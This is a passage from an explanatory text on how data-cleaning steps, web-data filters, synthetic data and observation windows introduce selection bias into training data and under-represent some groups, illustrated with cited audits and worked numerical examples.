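Eighty percent of the participants did not mention looking into why the values were missing. They were volunteers recruited through university mailing lists and social media, so the figure may not hold for the whole profession. Published work seems no better. Chen and Cummings cite a review of 152 studies of clinical prediction models, in which 56 studies gave no information on missing data and only seven included possible reasons for it.

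### Complete health records and sick patients

A hospital has a long record for a patient with heart failure and almost nothing for someone who came in once with a sprained wrist. Researchers who require a minimum amount of data for each patient, such as two blood tests in a year, therefore get a group that is sicker than the hospital's patients overall.

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) compared the records of sicker and healthier patients among 10,000 who had anaesthesia at three hospitals in New York. They used the health grade that anaesthesia staff give each patient, partly from direct examination, because they needed a measure that did not depend on how full the record was. Grade 1 is a healthy patient and grade 4 is one whose disease constantly threatens their life. After adjusting for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure and type of admission, they found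 that grade 4 patients had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results over the previous year as grade 1 patients, and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders.

A quarter of the patients had no laboratory results and 54 percent had no medication orders, so a rule requiring either would exclude many people. Patients can also have fuller records for reasons other than illness. Those in the pregnancy and childbirth category averaged 6.3 days with laboratory results, compared with 5.2 days for patients with circulatory disease.

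Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"*, applied every combination of 16 completeness filters to the records of 12 million patients at seven American health systems. The filters found fuller records. For example, 90.9 percent of patients with at least one medication had a recorded diagnosis, compared with 35.0 percent of all patients. But a separate database of insurance claims showed that most of the filters favoured older people and women, and that they could remove large numbers of people whose data were complete, since a healthy person's complete record can be short.

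Short records are also common among people who have trouble getting care. In *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025) tested 19 filters, one at a time, on four databases with about 12 million patients in total. At Cedars-Sinai, a hospital network in Los Angeles, requiring at least one recorded medication left 33 percent of the 4 million patients. There, 16 of the 19 filters removed a significantly larger share of Black patients' records than of white patients' records. Differences between groups were smaller in All of Us, an American research programme that deliberately recruits under-represented people.

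With millions of records, even a small difference is statistically significant, so the count of 16 shows a consistent pattern but not necessarily a large one. The comparison also leaves out many patients, because race was unknown for 36 percent of those at Cedars-Sinai and 60 percent of those at Columbia University's medical centre. The filters removed patients of unknown race more often than any other group. Acitores Cortina and colleagues did not test how the filters change a model's predictions and left that to future work.

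Removing incomplete records can exclude both people who needed little care and people who needed care but did not get it. These groups may offset each other in a simple comparison of average health, but a model trained without them could be wrong about both.

### Filling in missing values instead

The main alternative to deletion is imputation, which replaces each blank with an estimate so the record can stay. If the blanks in the example of groups A and B are in the inputs, imputation keeps all 200 of B's records and their true outcomes, so B's positive rate stays at 30 percent.

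The simplest imputation methods fill a blank with the column's mean or its most common value. Others predict the missing value from the record's other columns or copy it from similar records. Multiple imputation fills in the blanks several times with different plausible values, analyses each version and pools the results, so that the margin of error reflects uncertainty about the missing values. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025) reports a comparison in which a form of multiple imputation that predicts each column from the others did best on most datasets.

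Imputation can introduce errors of its own. Filling blanks with the mean makes a column look less varied than it is and weakens its correlation with other columns. Predicting missing values from the other columns assumes that people whose values are missing would have similar values to people who match them on those columns. If people with low credit scores tend to withhold them, the estimates will be too high.

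The fact that a value is missing can also help predict the outcome. In group B, 60 percent of the incomplete records are positive, compared with 10 percent of the complete ones. A developer can let the model use this pattern by adding a column that marks which values were missing, or by treating "missing" as a category. But the pattern may not hold after training, for example if a clinic redesigns its forms.

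Researchers have tested whether deletion or imputation treats groups more equally, with mixed results. Guha and colleagues trained and evaluated 26,400 models in a larger study of data cleaning, which included comparisons of imputing missing values with deleting the records that contained them. Imputation significantly improved accuracy in 43.5 percent of these comparisons and reduced it in 13 percent. Its effect on fairness depended on the measure. The gap between groups in the share of deserving people the model approved, such as for credit, widened in 37 percent of comparisons and narrowed in 15 percent. The gap in how often an approval was correct narrowed in 31 percent and widened in 22 percent. When the researchers compared people privileged or disadvantaged in two respects, such as white men and Black women, imputation narrowed both gaps more often than it widened them.

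Bhatti and colleagues removed values from three complete datasets, on credit, income and reoffending, at a missing-value rate of 50 percent. On average, deletion led to the smallest gaps between groups, and imputation (filling blanks) with the most common value or with values from similar records led to the largest. One plausible reason is that the most common value is usually the majority group's. An earlier comparison on six datasets, which Bhatti and colleagues review, also found that imputation was more accurate than deletion but less fair.

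These results do not show that deletion is safe. A gap between groups can narrow because the model gets worse for the better-served group. Bhatti and colleagues also dropped 3,620 incomplete records from the income dataset before the experiment and tested their models only on complete records, so they cannot show how well a model serves people whose records are incomplete. A bank cannot drop applications that have blanks, so its model has to be tested on them.

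### Trimming outliers

An outlier is a value far from the others in its column. One common rule flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. Another uses the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and flags any value more than 1.5 times that distance below the 25th percentile or above the 75th. Both rules are based only on how far a value is from the rest, so they can flag rare but correct values as well as errors.

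Suppose a hospital has heart rates for 980 adults, averaging 70 beats a minute, and 20 newborns, averaging 140, with a standard deviation of 10 within each group. Over all 1,000 records, the mean is 71.4 and the standard deviation is 14, so the first rule removes any heart rate above 113.4. This deletes practically every newborn and no adults, although 140 is a normal heart rate for a newborn. If newborns made up 20 percent of the records, the limit would be 173 and the rule would keep almost all of them.

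The interquartile rule works poorly on skewed columns. If more than three quarters of people have no investment income, the 25th and 75th percentiles are both zero, and the rule flags everyone who has any as an outlier.

Guha and colleagues tested both rules, along with an algorithm that flags records that are unusual as a whole. They replaced the flagged values with the column's mean, median or most common value. This made accuracy significantly worse in 47.6 percent of comparisons and better in 22.2 percent. The gap between groups in how many deserving people the model approved widened in 48.7 percent and narrowed in 3.7 percent. The interquartile rule harmed fairness most often, probably because it flagged so many sound records. The study replaced values instead of deleting records, so its figures do not measure the effect of deletion, but they suggest that the rules often flag valid values.

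Some analysts remove rare groups directly. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) found that even researchers who study fairness often delete small minority groups during processing, or merge several of them into a single "other" group. Deleting a group that is too small for a reliable estimate hides the shortage of data from anyone who uses the model. Merging keeps the records, but a model that works badly for one of the merged groups can then look acceptable on average.

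### Discarding poor images and recordings

Developers often discard images that are blurred or dark, and recordings with too much noise or movement. Quality depends on the person being photographed or recorded as well as the equipment. A cataract clouds photographs of the retina, for example, so a filter that keeps only sharp photographs removes patients who have both a cataract and the disease the model is meant to detect.

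In brain research, head movement blurs magnetic resonance scans, and young children and people with tremors or attention disorders find it harder to lie still. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, but standard caps and electrodes do not work well with coarse, curly hair, which makes it harder to include many Black participants.

A strict limit on movement may remove the patients with the most severe symptoms, leaving a model to learn from mild cases. If the limit is loose and patients move more than healthy volunteers, the model may learn to detect movement instead of the disease. Shorter scans, repeat recordings and electrodes designed for more types of hair avoid this choice by producing fewer bad recordings.

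### Removing duplicates

Data cleaning removes duplicates because a duplicated case counts twice, and a model can score well by memorising a case that appears in both the training and test sets. The strictest rule deletes a row only if it is identical to another. Looser rules match records on details such as name and date of birth, and can wrongly treat two people as one, especially in communities where many people share a few surnames.

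Identical rows can belong to different people. A survey with three yes-or-no questions allows only eight different sets of answers. Removing duplicates from 1,000 responses would leave at most eight rows, and a set of answers that 600 people gave would count the same as one that two people gave. An identification number for each respondent prevents this.

Keeping one record per patient is a sensible way to stop frequent visitors from dominating a dataset, but the analyst has to choose which record to keep. For a disease that gets worse over time, keeping each patient's first visit will tend to produce a dataset of milder cases than keeping the last.

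### Attention and performance checks

Psychologists, and companies that pay people to answer questions online, often include check questions with an obvious right answer and discard the data of anyone who fails them. They may also discard data from people who respond too quickly or make too many mistakes.

Some people who fail attention checks are clicking at random, and their answers are only noise. Others are trying but have trouble concentrating, or are reading in a second language. People with strong symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) tend to fail more often, as do less conscientious people. If the study is about attention or conscientiousness, excluding people who fail narrows the range of the trait it is meant to measure, which can make the trait's effects look weaker than they are.

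Requiring a minimum score is riskier than using a check question, because it can exclude people directly based on the outcome being studied. The psychologist in the first section did this by discarding unfinished memory tests. Checking whether participants had read the instructions would have been safer, as long as poor memory did not also make people fail that check.

### The case for cleaning

Faulty records can bias a model as well. Suppose 990 patients have an average age of 50, and a clerk enters 999 for another 10 whose age is unknown. The average rises to 59.5.

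In *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011) compared results from a hospital's electronic records with a reliable reference for a group of pneumonia patients. The simple approach came close to the reference, but errors in a minority of cases shifted the death rate substantially. Narrowing the group of patients improved the result, though they warn that a much narrower group might have its own biases, which would be hard to estimate.

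*Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* argues that many patients have too little data and should be left out of research, while accepting that excluding them tends to leave a less healthy sample. Someone who gets most of their care elsewhere can look healthy in one hospital's records because their diagnoses are in another's. The paper recommends including only patients who get their primary care from the organisation that keeps the records. This rule is meant to select patients whose illnesses the organisation would know about, whereas requiring a minimum number of blood tests favours people who are already ill.

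Other exclusions define the target population. A model that predicts complications of pregnancy does not need records from people who are not pregnant. In a US census dataset that Guha and colleagues used, occupation is blank for people under 18 because the question does not apply to them. Researchers modeling adult earnings can leave out these records, but those building a model for everyone should treat "not applicable" as an answer.

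### Telling a justified exclusion from a harmful one

Excluding a record is easiest to justify if the model will never be used on such a record. This applies to duplicate rows and to dummy patients that programmers created to test the software. But emergency departments do see patients who have not had a blood test, so a model for emergency patients should not be built only on those who had one. Ho and Beyan advise analysts to learn how the data were collected before deciding what to exclude.

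Analysts should also compare the excluded cases with the retained ones, by group and by outcome. In the example of groups A and B, deletion removes 12 percent of all records, but 5 percent of A and 40 percent of B. Within B, 60 percent of the excluded cases are positive, compared with 10 percent of the retained ones. Acitores Cortina and colleagues recommend that researchers report the size of each group before and after filtering.

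Software can make this comparison after every step. Borland, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Selection Bias Tracking and Detailed Subset Comparison for High-Dimensional Data*, built a tool that draws each filtering step as a branch of a tree and measures how far the remaining patients have drifted from the starting group. It uses the Hellinger distance, which for two sets of proportions p and q is

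H = √(½ × Σ(√p − √q)²)

The distance is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if they are as different as possible. In the example, it is 0.06 for B's share of the data and 0.18 for B's positive rate, so an analyst who checked only the groups' shares would miss the larger shift. The tool checks every recorded variable because filtering on one can change the distribution of another. For instance, selecting patients who take one drug leaves few who take a second drug that is unsafe to combine with it.

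A comparison may still not reveal why records are incomplete. *From Manual Search to Artificial Intelligence* studied how patients with one disease move through diagnosis and treatment. It excluded 29.7 percent of diagnosed patients from some analyses because they had no recorded prescription for the disease. The results describe care accurately if those patients were never treated, but if doctors treated them without recording it, the estimates of how many patients start treatment, and how soon, are biased. The study concludes that only a link to outside prescription data could distinguish between the two explanations.

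Analysts can check how much a result depends on an exclusion rule by rerunning the analysis with the outliers kept, the cut-off moved, or the missing values imputed instead of the records deleted. If a group's positive rate is 10 percent under one rule and 30 percent under another, the result depends on the cleaning, and the analyst has to find out which rule is right. Agreement between the rules is weaker evidence that the cleaning doesn't matter, since they may all exclude the same people. For a predictive model, analysts should test every version on the same cases, including incomplete and unusual ones like those expected in use. Otherwise a stricter rule can appear to improve the model just by removing the hardest cases from the test.

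## How search queries and automatic filters decide what is collected

Search engines, detectors and filters discard most candidates for a web dataset before anyone sees them. The people who build the dataset can therefore rarely go back and look at what was excluded, unlike an analyst who deletes incomplete hospital records. Many image datasets began with a list of words that their makers typed into a search engine. Most large text datasets and many recent image datasets begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which their makers put through a series of filters.

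Losses compound across successive filters, so a group's share of a dataset can fall sharply even when no single filter looks drastic. Suppose two groups have equal numbers of pages, and each of four filters keeps 90 percent of the first group's pages and 70 percent of the second's. If the filters act independently, 66 percent of the first group's pages and 24 percent of the second's remain, and the second group's share of the dataset falls from half to 27 percent.

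### Search words and typical views

Image search engines rely heavily on the words around a picture and put the closest matches first. A search for "chair" returns many product photographs, each showing one well-lit chair from the front on a plain background. A chair half hidden under laundry is more likely to appear in a photograph captioned "my messy room", which the query doesn't match.

Suppose 10 percent of all photographs containing a chair show it in the typical way, and a search is 20 times as likely to return one of these as one of the others. Typical views will then make up 69 percent of the results. People who check the results can remove pictures without chairs, but they can't recover the chairs that the search missed. A model trained on the results has seen a narrow range of chairs, a problem called spectrum bias.

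The language of a query also affects which images are collected. A search for the English word "bridegroom" may miss a photograph of an Indian wedding with a caption in Telugu. A dataset maker who searches only in English can collect thousands of photographs of bridegrooms, nearly all of them showing men in dark suits.

### Faces that a detector can find

Some datasets contain only what an automatic detector found. Labeled Faces in the Wild, released in 2007, is a collection of about 13,000 photographs from news websites. It was the standard test of face recognition for years. Its makers ran an early face detector, Viola-Jones, over the photographs and kept the faces it found. The detector worked best on upright faces seen from the front, so faces in profile, in deep shadow or partly covered are rare in the collection.

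A test set that contains only faces found by an automatic detector can make a recognition system look more accurate than it is. Suppose the detector finds 95 percent of frontal faces and 30 percent of faces turned to the side, and both are equally common. A system that correctly identifies 98 percent of the frontal faces and 70 percent of the turned ones will score 91 percent on the detected faces, but its accuracy on all faces is 84 percent. The higher figure is right for a product that uses the same detector and ignores every face the detector misses, but that product doesn't work at all for the people it misses.

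### The countries in image datasets

*No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) estimated where the photographs in two widely used image datasets came from. ImageNet had 14 million images in its 2011 release. Open Images has about 9 million, all under Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse. Among the photographs whose origin the researchers could identify, 45 percent of ImageNet's and 32 percent of Open Images' came from the United States. In each dataset, about 1 percent came from China and about 2 percent from India. These shares are rough, because the researchers could identify the origin of only about 2 million Open Images photographs and a smaller proportion of ImageNet's.

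To test whether the imbalance affects models, Shankar and colleagues asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web images that matched certain labels and came from a community they identified with. They ran two public classifiers, one trained on each dataset, on these images. Both gave the label "bridegroom" a much lower probability for the Hyderabad images of bridegrooms than for those in the datasets' own test images. The ImageNet classifier often misclassified the Hyderabad bridegrooms as chain mail, a type of armour.

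That comparison alone doesn't prove that geography was the cause, since a dataset's own test images come from the same source as its training images and may be easier to classify for that reason. But the researchers also compared web photographs from different countries. The Open Images classifier gave high confidence to most photographs of American bridegrooms, while its confidence varied much more for those from Ethiopia and Pakistan. For some other labels, the results hardly differed between countries. The study reports distributions of the classifier's confidence and doesn't give accuracy rates by country.

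The true gap may be larger, because the test left out wedding photographs that image classifiers failed to recognise. The people in Hyderabad found their images through web search, which relies partly on such classifiers, and the researchers used another classifier to pick out the web photographs from each country.

### Blocked words

Builders of text datasets discard most of the text they start with. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a collection of English web pages that Google researchers made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes the filtering rules. They remove any line that has fewer than three words or doesn't end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, and any page with fewer than five sentences. They also remove any page to which an automatic language detector assigns less than a 99 percent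 probability of being in English, and any page that contains even one word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. The list was originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

The word list removed about 30 million of the 395 million pages that had passed the other rules. The removed pages were 8 percent of the total but held 21 percent of the text. They were on average more than three times as long as the pages that stayed, probably in part because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

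Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a sample of 50 removed pages containing "lesbian" or "gay", 22 percent of the pages with "lesbian" and 36 percent of the pages with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

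The researchers also ran the pages through a model that predicts which variety of English a text uses. The word list removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent in white-aligned English. After filtering, African American English accounted for 0.07 percent of the pages. These figures imply that its share was only about 0.11 percent before the word list was applied. The list made the shortage worse, but most of the shortage came from earlier steps or from errors by the dialect model, which was trained on tweets and may not suit web pages.

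Developers still use word lists. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters for harmful text, including C4's list of sexual terms, on pages from a 2024 crawl. The word list flagged 76.8 percent of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender (non-transgender) people. It flagged 61.4 percent of sentences mentioning women and 47.3 percent of those mentioning men.

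The study may well have found a real difference between groups, but these percentages can't show how large it is across all sentences, because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. Suppose the word list flags 10 percent of all sentences about each of two groups, and the other filters flag a further 10 percent of those about the first group but only 3 percent of those about the second. Among flagged sentences, the word list's rate is 50 percent for the first group and 77 percent for the second, although overall it flags sentences about both groups equally often.

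Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences that the filters flagged. The researchers chose many sentences because the automatic systems disagreed on them, so the filters' error rate on ordinary text could be lower.

### How a quality classifier works

Word lists and simple rules leave a lot of advertising, spam and repetitive text in a dataset. Many developers therefore add a quality classifier, which scores each page by its likeness to a reference set of text that the developers consider good. To train one, they collect reference text, such as Wikipedia articles or books, and a random sample of web pages. The classifier learns to tell the two apart. A common version counts the words on a page and calculates

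score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …))

where c₁ is the number of times the first word appears and w₁ is its weight. The weights are positive for words that are typical of the reference text and negative for words that are typical of the random pages, and b is a constant. If the training data contain equal amounts of both kinds of text, a page with a score of 0.9 is, according to the classifier, nine times as typical of the reference set as of the web in general. The developers then keep the pages above a threshold, or keep each page with a probability that rises with its score.

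OpenAI chose training text for its language model GPT-3 with a classifier that scored pages by how closely their vocabulary matched that of a reference set. Such a score reflects whether a page is true, useful or well written only to the extent that those qualities correlate with that vocabulary. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) summarise an earlier audit that applied a copy of the classifier to American high school newspapers. Newspapers from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas were more likely to pass. The scores did not match other measures of quality, such as factual accuracy or literary acclaim.

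Lucy and colleagues carried out a larger audit of 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, on which the owners describe themselves. They took one other page from each website and ran ten filters on those pages, some measuring quality and others checking whether the page was in English. Topic usually affected the quality scores more than location or whether the owner was a person or an organisation. When they used the copy of GPT-3's classifier to discard the lowest-scoring 10 percent of pages, it removed 33 percent of pages by home inspectors and 24 percent of those by estate agents. When they kept only the highest-scoring 10 percent, 38 percent of pages by news correspondents remained.

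The researchers expected organisations, which can afford editors, to score higher than individuals, but individuals' pages generally did better. They also unexpectedly found no significant link between a country's wealth and its scores. Location still mattered in the filters for English, one of which was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. That filter sometimes misclassified English text full of foreign names as another language, though some of the pages did contain two languages. When the researchers compared pages on the same topic, Asian pages still scored lowest on every English filter.

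Some people don't want companies to train models on their writing, as Lucy and colleagues point out, so removing a page isn't always a loss for its author.

### Newer quality classifiers

More recent classifiers learn from grades given by a large language model. To build FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, developers had a large language model grade a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Grading every page this way would have cost too much, so they trained a much smaller model to predict the grades and kept the pages it scored at least 3.

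Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether these scores depend on content or style. They told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two similar Nvidia classifiers rose more. Between 5 and 7 percent of the pages, depending on the classifier, went from failing to passing. These figures are approximate because a model can add or lose information by accident when rewriting.

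The rewritten pages also scored higher on average in all 26 subject areas. Scores before rewriting varied widely by subject, with science among the highest, so a single threshold keeps a larger share of some subjects than of others. This is useful for a model that has to answer science questions, but not for one that has to understand a low-scoring subject.

The original grades are part of the problem. Three people graded each of 100 pages using the same instructions as the language model, and their grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on typical pages.

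*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that quality classifiers can respond to irrelevant features, such as a text's length, even when their reference set comes directly from the tests used to evaluate the finished model. Quality filters don't reliably make a dataset safer either. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested several of them and found that most of the toxic text remained.

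### Matching pictures to captions

The makers of the largest image datasets now take pictures from Common Crawl instead of searching for a list of words. With each picture they collect its "alt text", which a web page supplies for people who can't see the picture, and they exclude pictures that have none. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, cite a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1 percent of home page images had no alt text. Many website owners write alt text to attract search engines rather than to describe the picture, so dataset makers need a way to discard pictures that don't match their text.

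The standard way is to use CLIP, a model from OpenAI that turns a picture and a text into two lists of numbers, u and v. OpenAI trained it to make the lists similar for a picture and its own caption, and dissimilar for mismatched pairs. The filter calculates their cosine similarity

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. DataComp, a research competition for designing data filters, supplies a pool of 12.8 billion pairs. Its standard CLIP filter keeps the 30 percent with the highest similarity, which for one version of CLIP means a score above 0.243.

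Hong and colleagues reproduced this filter on a smaller pool of 12.8 million pairs. CLIP had learned from English captions, and 48 percent of pairs with English text passed, compared with 30 percent of all pairs. Filtering therefore raised the share of pairs with English text from 35.5 percent to about 57 percent. Pairs passed less often if they came from websites with non-Western country domains or if their text mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people. Pairs from stock photo websites passed most often, probably because the companies write an accurate English description for each picture they sell.

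Hong and colleagues also looked at 11,000 pictures in which face analysis software found exactly one face. The software labelled 42.1 percent more of the faces male than female before filtering, and 63.9 percent more afterwards. They call this exclusion amplification, because the filter removed a larger share of a group that was already under-represented. This did not happen to every minority, as faces classed as Black passed the filter most often, followed by those classed as white and then those classed as Asian.

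All of these groups are based on software's guesses or on keywords. The audit also can't show whether CLIP scores equally good captions differently for different groups, or whether some groups' pictures come from websites with worse captions. Either would produce the same imbalance in the final dataset, but a better filter would fix only the first.

### Filters for other languages

A dataset in a less common language depends heavily on the detector that identifies each page's language. Suppose a crawl contains 1,000 pages in a small language and 1 million in a larger, closely related one. A detector that recognises 95 percent of the first and mislabels only 1 percent of the second as the first will return 950 correct pages and 10,000 wrong ones, so 91 percent of the dataset will be in the wrong language. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a collection of web text in more than a thousand languages,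 reports cases as bad as this. In about a third of some 1,900 languages, the contamination score was above 10 percent.

The dataset's makers responded by keeping only pages that contained words distinctive of the language. For some languages, such as pidgins based on English, the word lists were too short and strict, and the filter removed pages that really were in the language. The makers therefore also kept any page whose web address suggested the right language, for example by containing its name. They checked three of the less common languages by hand and found that the share of correct pages had risen by almost 30 percent for some. The filter improved the data, but it can still remove genuine pages that use few of the listed words and whose address doesn't suggest the language.

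Rules written for one language can fail in another. C4 drops lines that don't end in punctuation, but people often leave out final punctuation in informal Arabic. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a multilingual dataset, therefore accepts Arabic pages with no final punctuation at all and applies stricter limits to languages written in the Latin alphabet.

*propella-1* (2026) concludes that a single quality threshold for all languages may be too strict for some and too lenient for others. It compared the pages that FineWeb2's process kept in German, Spanish, French, Italian, Swedish and Finnish. The pages' quality, educational value and amount of advertising differed considerably between languages, probably because the languages' websites differ.

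Developers also have to check a classifier in the language they will use it on. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), on building an Arabic language model, tested three quality classifiers. On one set of pages, two of them had high accuracy but did not correctly identify any of the good pages. This can happen when nearly all the pages are bad. If 95 of 100 pages are bad, a classifier that rejects every page is 95 percent accurate.

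*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) trained multilingual classifiers from English ones, partly through machine translation. These classifiers performed as well as ones built for many languages from the start, and the paper reports no bias towards English content. Scores did shift in languages absent from the training data. A shift needn't change the ranking of pages within a language, so developers may be able to handle it by keeping a fixed percentage of each language's pages instead of applying one cut-off score.

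### Rare cases in synthetic data

Some developers replace or extend real data with synthetic data, which a model generates to resemble the original. They may want to protect people's privacy or to get more examples. But a rare case can disappear in the process even if the generator has learned every frequency exactly. If a category makes up a share p of the real data, the chance that it is missing from n synthetic records is

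(1 − p)^n

If a category has one person in a dataset of 30,000, a synthetic copy of the same size has a 37 percent chance of including nobody in that category. A generator that underestimates rare categories will lose more of them. A second generator trained on the synthetic data can't restore a category that is missing from it.

AIthropology Lab's *Sweden · When the infrequent disappears from the model* (2026) describes an experiment by Ericka Johnson and Saghi Hajisharif, who made synthetic versions of a US census dataset. The real data included people born in 40 countries. One synthetic version included only 31, and the missing countries had very few people in the original data.

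The generators also changed how often traits occurred together. The real data had one record that combined "husband" with "female", while a synthetic version had 259. That version also had 333 people who were both single and a husband or wife. A developer who compared only the percentages of women and husbands in the two datasets could easily miss these changes.

Missing categories are fairly easy to find if the real data are still available. *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026) counts the records in each category of the real and synthetic data, flags any category missing from the synthetic data, and trains the generator further until it produces records for the missing categories. This restores only what was in the real data, so it can't add people whom the original survey never reached.

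*Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) tested whether generated images help classifiers in fields with few real examples, and found little or no improvement over conventional ways of varying the real images. When made to go beyond the range of their training data, the generators often produced images with impossible anatomy. The paper notes that synthetic images have worked for everyday subjects, where generators have plenty of real photographs to learn from.

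### What benchmark scores can detect

Developers filter web data because models trained on the filtered data score higher on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. DataComp's makers trained models on differently filtered versions of the same pool and compared them on tests including ImageNet. According to Hong and colleagues, the best of these filters included CLIP filtering. For text, *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes how the makers of the RefinedWeb dataset used strict rules and heavy removal of duplicates to make web text perform as well as hand-picked collections. Even Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, who criticise quality classifiers, accept that these classifiers have led to better language models.

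Lucy and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which discarding too much text with a quality filter made a model worse at some tasks. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* found that the best share of text to keep depends on the computing power available for training. It also concluded that quality filtering helps because it removes bad text, not because the remaining text resembles the reference set. If so, developers could perhaps get much of the benefit by removing only the worst pages, which would discard fewer unusual but sound ones.

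Benchmarks can reveal harm to a group only if they contain enough cases from that group and report its results separately. Suppose 2 percent of a benchmark's photographs come from India. A new filter raises a model's accuracy from 70 to 74 percent on the other photographs but lowers it from 60 to 40 percent on the Indian ones. The overall score rises from 69.8 to 73.3 percent, and the developers adopt the filter. If half of the photographs had been Indian, the score would have fallen from 65 to 57 percent.

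ImageNet has about the same proportion of Indian photographs, so a developer who chooses a filter based on its ImageNet score is using a test with much the same geographic imbalance as the training data.

A filter that keeps pages resembling Wikipedia may also raise scores on benchmarks built from Wikipedia partly by keeping the benchmarks' own text. Dodge and colleagues found that 54 percent of the sentences in one such question-answering test appeared word for word in C4.

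The audits show what the filters removed, but most didn't involve training models with and without the removed text, so they don't show how much worse a model becomes for the people concerned. Stranisci and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Xu and colleagues reporting that filtering out text with identity terms could make a model perform worse for the affected community. To test a filter directly, researchers could train two models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered, then compare them on text by and about the groups whose text the filter removes most.

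Such tests need benchmarks for many more places and cultures, and a way to check them against the training data. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) labelled 277 cultural benchmarks by language, region and topic. They also tried to assign a region to each of the 30.9 billion pages in FineWeb and FineWeb2 from its web address, but could do so for only 26 percent. Where they could check their most confident labels against the region declared on the page, only 41 percent matched. A developer whose model does badly on questions about one country will often be unable to tell how much text from that country the model was trained on.

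## How observation windows hide cases and outcomes

Time limits can affect which cases a dataset includes, even when nobody deletes records or filters out pages. An observation window is the period in which a case must appear, or its outcome must occur, for a dataset to record it. A disease registry that opened in 2015 misses cases that ended before then, and a study that follows each patient for a year misses outcomes that occur later. A one-day window is also more likely to capture long-lasting cases than short ones.

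### Cases that ended before recording began

Survivorship bias arises when a dataset contains only cases that lasted long enough to be recorded. Suppose an analyst downloads ten years of accounts for every company now on a stock exchange. Companies that went bankrupt during those years are missing. A model trained on the accounts may learn that heavy borrowing is safer than it is, because the data include only the heavy borrowers that survived.

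Statisticians call a dataset left-truncated when it includes only cases that lasted until some entry date. Suppose a disease kills 30 percent of patients in the first year after diagnosis and 10 percent of the survivors in the second. A hospital opens a registry a year after 1,000 people received the diagnosis. The 700 who are still alive enrol, and 70 of them die over the next year. An analyst who treats the 700 as if the registry had followed them since diagnosis will report a two-year death rate of 10 percent. The true rate is 37 percent, because another 300 people died before the registry opened.

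To correct this, analysts count each patient as at risk only from the day they enrolled. The 700 then provide evidence only about the second year after diagnosis. The first-year death rate has to come from people who enrolled at diagnosis, after the registry opened. If 30 percent of them die within a year, the two-year survival rate is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 percent, so the correct death rate is 37 percent. The calculation assumes that earlier and later patients face the same risks, which would be false if a better treatment had arrived in the meantime.

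An observation window can also exclude people who die before it ends. Developers who predict deaths in intensive care from the first 24 hours of measurements often train only on patients who stayed at least that long. Such a model may be accurate for patients on their second day, but it is unreliable for patients who have just arrived, because its training data excludes everyone who died on the first day.

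### Snapshots and long-lasting cases

Length bias arises because a case that lasts longer is more likely to be under way on the day someone takes a snapshot. Suppose spells of unemployment last either 1 month or 12 months, and equal numbers of each start every month. On a given day, the short spells under way are those that started in the past month, and the long ones are those that started in the past 12 months, so there are 12 long spells for every short one. In a snapshot, 92 percent of spells are long, and the mean length is (1 × 1 + 12 × 12)/13, or 11.2 months, compared with 6.5 months for all spells that start.

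In general, if the lengths of all spells have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

mean length in a snapshot = μ + σ²/μ

The bias is zero if all spells last equally long, and it grows with the variation in their lengths. In the example, σ is 5.5 months, so the snapshot overstates the mean spell length by 5.5²/6.5, or about 4.7 months.

A model trained on the snapshot to predict which spells will be long would overstate the risk for everyone. As with deliberately over-sampled patients, selection depends only on the outcome, so the developer can correct the predictions by dividing the odds, in this case by 12. This turns a predicted risk of 80 percent into 25 percent. If spell lengths vary more widely, the developer can weight each spell by one divided by its length.

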